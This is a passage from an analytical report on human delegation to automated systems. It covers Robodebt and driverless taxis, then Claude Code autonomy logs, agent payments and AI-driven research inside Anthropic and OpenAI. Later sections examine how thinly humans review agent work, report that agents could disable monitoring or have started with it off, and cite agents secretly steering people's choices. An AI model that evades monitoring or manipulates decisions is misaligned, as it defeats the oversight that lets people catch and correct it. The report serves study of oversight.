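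Companies wait much longer to gain authority than Cruise took to lose it. On 28 January 2026, Waymo filed a request with the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which regulates paid rides. The commission approved it on 14 August, six and a half months later, allowing Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation to determine what people owed the government. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Computers compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. They often used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over the year.

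Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. They earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The calculation would treat them as having earned A$500 even in the fortnights when they earned nothing, and the department could demand some of the benefits back. A caseworker could have avoided the error by checking the dates on the payslips.

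*Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it defines them more broadly.

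The scheme began in July 2015, and by the end of 2016 the public was criticising it heavily. The government persisted until November 2019, when it announced it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero and settled a class action by the victims. The New Daily (2023) reported that the settlement was worth A$1.2 billion.

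A new government set up the royal commission on 18 August 2022, and the commission reported on 7 July 2023, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into Robodebt*. It found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", Mortgage Business reported. A sealed chapter of its report, which Canberra Daily says became public nearly two and a half years later, recommended investigating politicians and public servants.

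Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time in those four and a half years. The benefit recipients lacked control, and had to persuade the department that its calculation was wrong. Robodebt is therefore much better evidence for Wiener's fear that some people would use machines to control others than for the prediction that machines would take control.

### How people took authority back

Delegation to automated systems rose and mostly stayed high in futures markets, aircraft and driverless taxis. Robodebt was the only case in which the government abandoned the automated decision altogether. The table compares the main attempts to take authority back from these systems.

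| Case | Who took authority back | How long it took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 2010 | The exchange, using a rule already in its computer | About 13 minutes from the start of the sale | Trading resumed after five seconds |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Aviation regulators | Less than five months from the first crash, and days from the second | The FAA let it fly again after 20 months, with less powerful software |
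| Cruise, 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | 22 days from the collision | Cruise never resumed its driverless service, but Waymo expanded |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Waymo | One day from the incidents in the Bay Area | Freeway driving began to resume after about five weeks |
| Robodebt, 2019 | The Australian government, facing defeat in court | About three years from heavy public criticism | The government cancelled the debts and paid a settlement |

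Robodebt used the simplest calculation in the table and took the longest to stop, so the sophistication of the machine does not explain these differences. It probably lasted so long because its errors were harder to notice than a crash. An incorrect debt letter looks much like a correct one, and people who owe money to the government find it hard to get a hearing. The department also expected to recover money from the scheme, so it had less reason to stop it than Waymo had to stop its cars driving into roadworks.

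It also mattered who could act and whether they already had the power. The exchange had programmed its pause before the crash, and California's rules already allowed officials to suspend a permit at once. Robodebt needed no outside permit that a regulator could suspend, so its victims had to go to court, which takes years.

In every case, people had an alternative to the automated system. San Francisco still had taxi drivers when Cruise left, airlines had other aircraft, and Australia could keep paying benefits without averaging people's incomes. These cases show that people can take back authority while an alternative exists, but they are little evidence of what would happen once it had disappeared, which is the situation that control by dependence describes. Futures markets may be closest to that situation, but no regulator has tried to go back to having people place every order.

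The cases also don't show how often people succeed in stopping harmful systems. Most are famous because something went badly wrong and somebody eventually stopped it. A system that nobody managed to stop might not have had a royal commission, and might still be harming people.

### Why the shares cannot be added together

These records cannot be meaningfully combined into one index of how much people have delegated to machines, because they measure different things. The 84 per cent for currency futures is a share of contracts traded, and the 90 per cent for aircraft is a share of flying time. An average would also not show how much each part matters. The tenth of a flight without automation, for example, generally includes the take-off.

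Counting decisions instead would let the most frequent ones dominate the total. Traders exchanged 176 million contracts in the Nasdaq-100 market alone in two years. The 433,000 people with Robodebt debts equal about a quarter of one per cent of that number, so an index that added people to contracts would hardly change when the government abandoned the scheme.

Even within a single service, delegation can appear to grow by one measure and shrink by another. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's miles in California rose by 18 per cent while its rides fell by 3 per cent.

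## How much independence users give AI agents

AI agents, like Waymo's taxis, leave a record of their work. Anthropic's usage logs for Claude Code, its programming agent, show how long the agent runs and when the user stops it. These logs come closer to measuring autonomy than METR's tests do, because the users have their own work to finish and can step in at any time. Anthropic has published several studies of its logs, but it sells the agents and so has an interest in the results, and outsiders can't check them against the original conversations.

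### How Anthropic analyses its logs

Anthropic's researchers study conversations without reading them, using Clio, a tool in which language models do the reading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for conversations in which people might be giving up their own judgement to Claude. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model graded the rest on fixed scales and wrote short descriptions of what the user and Claude did. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. If several hundred people asked Claude to write texts to a former partner, the researchers would learn roughly how many there were and what they tended to ask for, but would not see any of the texts.

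The logs leave out a lot. Many businesses build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic sees these agents' separate tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) but can't reliably join them into a whole job. It doesn't know whether anyone at the business checks the result, or whether a share trade that Claude orders is real or part of a test. The logs also don't cover agents that run on other companies' models.

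### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

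Turn length then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday and moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is also a crude measure of autonomy. If a new model does in 20 minutes what the old one did in 40, its turns are half as long even though the user has delegated just as much.

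Anthropic thinks that models could already handle more independence than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out, as if users were slowly coming to trust the models they had. Another is that Anthropic's own staff stepped in less often per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest turns.

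The comparison with METR is the weakest of these reasons because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a time horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs. The smooth growth is better evidence, but a sudden gain in ability could also lead to a gradual rise in delegation, because people need time to find out what a new model can do. An overhang is still plausible, and if there is one, delegation could keep growing for some time even if the models stopped improving.

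### Approving and interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions had all its actions approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those who had reached 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

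These two results are consistent because approving and interrupting are alternative ways of supervising. Suppose the agent takes ten actions and the seventh is a mistake. A user who approves each action can refuse the seventh without interrupting, but a user who has turned on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. The second user interrupts more, despite making only one decision about the agent's work compared with at least seven for the first.

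Anthropic concludes that experienced users actively monitor the agent and haven't given up oversight, but this may be too generous. The Decoder reported the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced users. Experienced users left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't record whether they were watching during those turns. They may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder work.

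The figures also don't show that people come to trust the agent as they use it. The study compared users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). These questions are useful, but they give the user less control than they seem to, because a user who relies on them may never hear about the choices Claude makes without asking.

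Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that businesses had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

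### How much approval catches

Anthropic paid for an experiment to test whether people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research firm had 1,053 professional testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

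An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic wanted to show that its checker did better than they did. But ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, so most users probably do not read every command.

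Independent surveys can't easily detect whether people check an agent's actions before approving them. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, in which practitioners reported that the agents their organisations use tend to be simple and supervised by people. That agrees with the logs, in which a person appears to be involved in most actions. However, a programmer who clicks "yes" a hundred times a day without reading could truthfully report that a person approves every action. The survey and the logs both record that a person was involved, but only the experiment tested whether that person would stop a mistake.

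On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated checker the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. The checker allows safe actions, blocks risky ones, and prompts the user to take over if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. This moved Claude Code's default for these users from level five of the automation scale, where a person approves each action, to about level seven, where it acts and people can see what it did. Users can still switch back to approving each action.

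This change is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, that approving every action would fail and companies would find other controls that worked better. It also fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, since a machine has replaced a person in a routine decision by being cheaper and better at it. The change will also make later logs harder to interpret, because much of any rise in automatic approval after August 2026 will come from people who never touched the setting.

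### Who decides what to do and who decides how

Users are much more careful about plans than about single actions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take an action.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. If a shopkeeper wants a website to email receipts to customers, the planning decisions include what the receipt should contain and when the job is finished, while the execution decisions include which file to edit and what code to write. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

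This is better evidence about control than the length of a turn, because control includes setting a system's aims. Most users seem to have set the aims themselves and delegated the method, as they might with a human programmer. However, every decision counts equally in this measure. The shopkeeper could decide the colour, the wording and the typeface and still leave Claude to decide which customers' details to store.

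Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about 16 when it made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

People who knew more about the task delegated more. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users it rated as experts and five for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts. Only 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level and above.

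This is mildly reassuring about the prediction that machines would gain control through people's dependence on them, because the people who handed over the most were also best able to judge the result. It would be less reassuring if they learned their trade before agents existed and their successors never learn it. Seven months of logs can't show whether that will happen. The study also left out sessions that run without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of activity, and they presumably have the most autonomy.

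### When people hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues studied a more personal kind of delegation. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If they send a comment that doesn't express their position, their action doesn't fit their values.

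By this definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go using satellite navigation. Deferring to someone else is disempowering only if it leads a person to false beliefs or to choices that don't reflect their own values.

A single conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They sampled 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

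| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For actions, "mild" covers people who ask for advice on small decisions, such as whether to send a message now, and "severe" covers people who hand over many decisions in several parts of life. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

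The severe rates are uncertain because severe cases are so rare. The model graded about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe for beliefs. If it had wrongly given that grade to just one conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Its grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The researchers say that their rates are not precise.

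In about one conversation in 5,600, users appeared to act on what Claude told them in a way that didn't fit their values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". The true rate may be higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

Claude rarely pushed people into giving up their judgement; they asked it what to do, and it told them. They also gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, though less often when they seemed to have acted against their own values. This resembles Butler's account, in which people hand over decisions because they find it convenient. The conversations show people giving up their judgement, but not that they were unable to take it back, since they could all close the window and ask a friend. Only about one conversation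 in 2,500 showed severe dependence, in which the user seemed unable to get through the day without the AI.

The researchers also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for that long, so this finding comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The rise may therefore reflect a change in what people rate. For example, 5 of every 100 rated conversations might be potentially disempowering and 40 might be complaints about simple errors. If a better model cut those complaints to 10, the potentially disempowering share would rise from 5 to about 7 per cent without anyone behaving differently.

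The rise also roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between the other possible explanations.

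### Agents that can spend money

Personal agents can have a different kind of authority, because they can spend their users' money. Meta released one called Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails, book travel and buy things. By 21 October, more than 10 million people had set it up and a quarter of them used it every day, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that many users have also connected it to their email or calendars.

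On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). It has not published how many people use them. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), but most of them may never have asked an agent to buy anything.

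Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November for American subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so the agent never receives the real one. The agent has no authority to spend anything without the user's approval, which places it at level five of the automation scale.

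OpenAI launched the wallet with a check on every purchase, but it expects to relax this requirement. It foresees users handing purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on the amount, the type of goods or the period. Five months earlier, in June, it had announced a partnership with Visa that would eventually let agents pay without a manual checkout each time, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

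Some people can already give an agent more freedom through PayBox, a wallet that works with Claude and ChatGPT and holds money the user has deposited. Fortune (2026) reports that users can limit it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before it buys anything. A user who sets only the $100 limit has delegated every smaller purchase, and could lose a great deal if the agent made many of them.

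Sellers also limit what agents can do. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout feature, introduced in autumn 2025, didn't last long. Merchants thought its 4 per cent fee was too high, according to another article in Fortune (2026), so its failure is weak evidence of whether shoppers trusted it. A Visa executive said in the same article that most people were comfortable letting AI help them shop, but that letting it buy required "a whole different level of trust".

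Many of Muse's users seem to have that trust. Сизов reports that more than a quarter of "engaged" users had bought something through it, and that the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week, though Zuckerberg didn't say by how much.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published the total value of its agents' purchases. Meta's figures allow only a very rough guess. If "engaged" means the 2.5 million people who use Muse daily, and a quarter of them made one purchase of $200, they spent $125 million in the first six weeks. If it means all 10 million people who set Muse up, the total is $500 million. Repeat purchases would raise either figure. Meta also hasn't said how much of this spending people approved one purchase at a time. So nobody outside the companies can calculate how much money these agents spend without supervision,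 which is the measure Kulveit and colleagues proposed for AI systems.

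## Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies give their own agents some of the work that I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do. Inside Anthropic and OpenAI, agents write research code, run experiments and help build the models that will replace them. Control matters more here than in a shopping app because an agent with enough authority over this work could influence how its successors behave.

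Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that what outsiders know depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

### Anthropic's research automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The examples in the table are illustrative.

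| Level | Who does the work | Finding out why a training run keeps crashing |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI | An engineer reads the error logs alone |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with lesser amounts of help from AI | The engineer asks Claude what an error message means |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together | The engineer tells Claude which settings to test, then works out the cause |
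| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve | The engineer asks Claude to stop the crashes, then approves its repair |
| AL5 | AI, with nobody involved | Claude notices the crashes and repairs the fault |

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories, of which 378 were the narrowest. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model decided the level.

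By August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

Claude therefore produced most of the ratings of its own role. Using a second Claude as the judge guards against careless errors, but not against mistakes that both models tend to make. For example, they might give the engineer too little credit because Slack messages and code histories preserve everything the agent typed but little of what the engineer was thinking. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the access they need to check the figures.

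The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also make the change in daily work look more sudden than it was. Suppose that an engineer had to correct Claude five times during a typical task in February, but only twice in August. Many tasks could cross from AL3 to AL4 in those six months even though Claude had improved steadily. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. His conclusion assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter of it was.

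A person can keep all the authority over a task at AL4. If the engineer must approve Claude's repair before it takes effect, Claude has done nearly all the work but has no permission to change anything. This would be level five on the older ten-step scale of automation. The index measures who does the work. AL4 is defined on the assumption that somebody still approves the result, but the definition doesn't indicate how carefully they look at it.

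### Who does the work

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes between doing work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* to argue that companies are on the way to handing all three to agents. They call this "Handoff" and define it as complete when agents develop their own successors without human direction, review or authorisation.

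AI companies have delegated most of their hands-on work to AI systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. At OpenAI, agents put in 5.7 working days for every day a human researcher worked.

Agents are particularly good at reaching goals that someone else has set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

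Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves, but their method did not transfer cleanly to the full-sized models that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

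Agents' results are less impressive across the full range of a company's research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers gave to agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that delivers models to users. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's tests would do much better than 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks, so OpenAI's everyday research is evidently harder for agents than those tests.

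OpenAI's success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they gave a better model harder problems, the rate could fall even as they delegated more. The rate could also rise without any change in who has authority, because an agent that completes a task has still done what a researcher asked.

### What counts of agents and code leave out

The number of agents a company uses doesn't measure how much authority it has given them. A company could have 30,000 agents writing code and let none of them release it. If it then gave one more agent permission to release a new model to the public, that agent would have more authority than all the others together.

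Hours of work are an equally misleading measure of how much authority has been delegated. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. The agents solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics but made no binding decisions for anyone.

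In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It polled 130 research staff in March, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thought even this was somewhat too high.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In a February report, Anthropic had used the survey to support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence supported it.

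### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR later measured the results of the research instead of asking staff about their productivity. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

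METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The calculation used combined test scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| How METR calculated it | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
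|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that other companies had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one large jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

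METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20, AI would account for about eight of the extra ten. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR was much less certain that AI was the cause.

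METR's staff do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 15 to 30 per cent this year. But the finding covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress may have been slower on messier work.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check its important finding that nothing obvious was about to slow the research down. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

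Anthropic had also been more reassuring in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

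The amount of code increased eightfold, but staff estimated that output increased only fourfold, and models improved only about twice as fast. These measures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but counting activity clearly exaggerates what the agents contribute to research.

Even a doubled rate of progress doesn't show that Good's intelligence explosion has begun, because METR would have measured the same thing if AI had doubled the speed of research once and would never increase it again. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

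### Who reviews the agents' work

People at Anthropic check very little of the agents' work for signs of dangerous behaviour. One automated system checks actions before agents take them. In August it assessed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system reads the transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. Other software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50.

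Pistillo and colleagues used these numbers to estimate the share of transcripts that people see. The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. If people read 50 of them, they read about one in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 runs of its internal coding agents go to a person.

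These estimates cover only dedicated safety review. The Apollo report's summary goes beyond this evidence when it says that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity. An engineer who asks an agent for a program and then tests it has reviewed the work, even if nobody on the safety team has read the transcript. Anthropic's figures are also limited to its most-used internal platform.

Reading only a few transcripts would be reasonable if the monitors reliably picked out the dangerous ones. If one transcript in a million contained a sabotage attempt, there would be 50 to 100 attempts a week, and someone reading 50 random transcripts would almost never find one. Human reviewers therefore depend on the monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they monitor. OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring switched off, and Anthropic has acknowledged that agents could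 disable monitoring in simple ways.

Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting misbehaviour in records of real agents' work and counting what the monitors missed. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what gets through. Pistillo and colleagues recommend one and cite a precedent from airport security, where officials project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it might benefit from a rule that required it, but the idea is sound.

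A serious incident could also produce more warnings than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues slightly overstate the delay when they calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week, since they would take 100 weeks, or just under two years. Fifty is also the number of transcripts that reach people in an ordinary week, not the most they could read. Anthropic could presumably move more staff to the job in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how many or how quickly.

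There is a strong commercial reason to remove people from routine reviews. Anthropic has said that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues connect this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If *w* is the share of the original time spent waiting for people, and the agents do the rest *s* times as fast, then

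overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

With *w* at 0.8, doubling the agents' speed would make the whole session only 1.11 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would make it only 1.25 times as fast. Halving the waiting instead would cut a 100-minute session to 60 minutes, making it 1.67 times as fast.

The calculation exaggerates the pressure, because an engineer can supervise several sessions at once, and one can continue while another waits. Still, this is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company ran it on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so replacing some of their checks with automated review may well improve the product while leaving people less familiar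 with how it works.

### Who makes the decisions

People have delegated less of the decision-making than of the other work. Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would be serious or hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. On the public evidence, people still choose the general direction, and senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still authorise the serious steps.

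The index's rise to 26 per cent supports only the conclusion that Claude makes more of the small decisions on the way to a goal. Under Anthropic's definition of "AI leads", people approve the results. The Apollo report's summary says the rise means that companies increasingly hand over decisions such as whether a model is safe to release, but this is inconsistent with the body of the report, which says that the most important approvals remain with people.

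Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has said that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it could build such a system and still require a person to authorise what the system does, and the handover would then be incomplete by Apollo's definition.

Agents may be getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 won 64 per cent. The test does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments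 when they had gone wrong. The improvement between models is more informative, though it relies on Claude as the judge.

A person can also approve a decision without really making it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents with secret instructions to favour one option helped the participants, who chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If a chief scientist relied on a similar agent to compare two training plans, their signature would not show whether they or the agent had made the choice.

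### Which resources agents control

Agents inside these companies can use computing time, run programs and assign hours of work to other agents. In the project on supervising stronger models, agents used about $18,000 of computing on experiments they had designed. This is the clearest public example of agents choosing how to use a substantial resource, although a person had decided the project was worth doing.

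OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. This figure doesn't show how much the agents themselves were allowed to spend. A researcher could reach it by giving detailed instructions to hundreds of agents that all needed permission to start an experiment.

The published figures do not show how much computing an agent may use without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose this, along with which training runs and tests agents can access. Computing is a good measure of an agent's authority because research depends heavily on it. An agent that can speed up one program has little influence over the next model, while one that can start large training runs might determine how that model learns.

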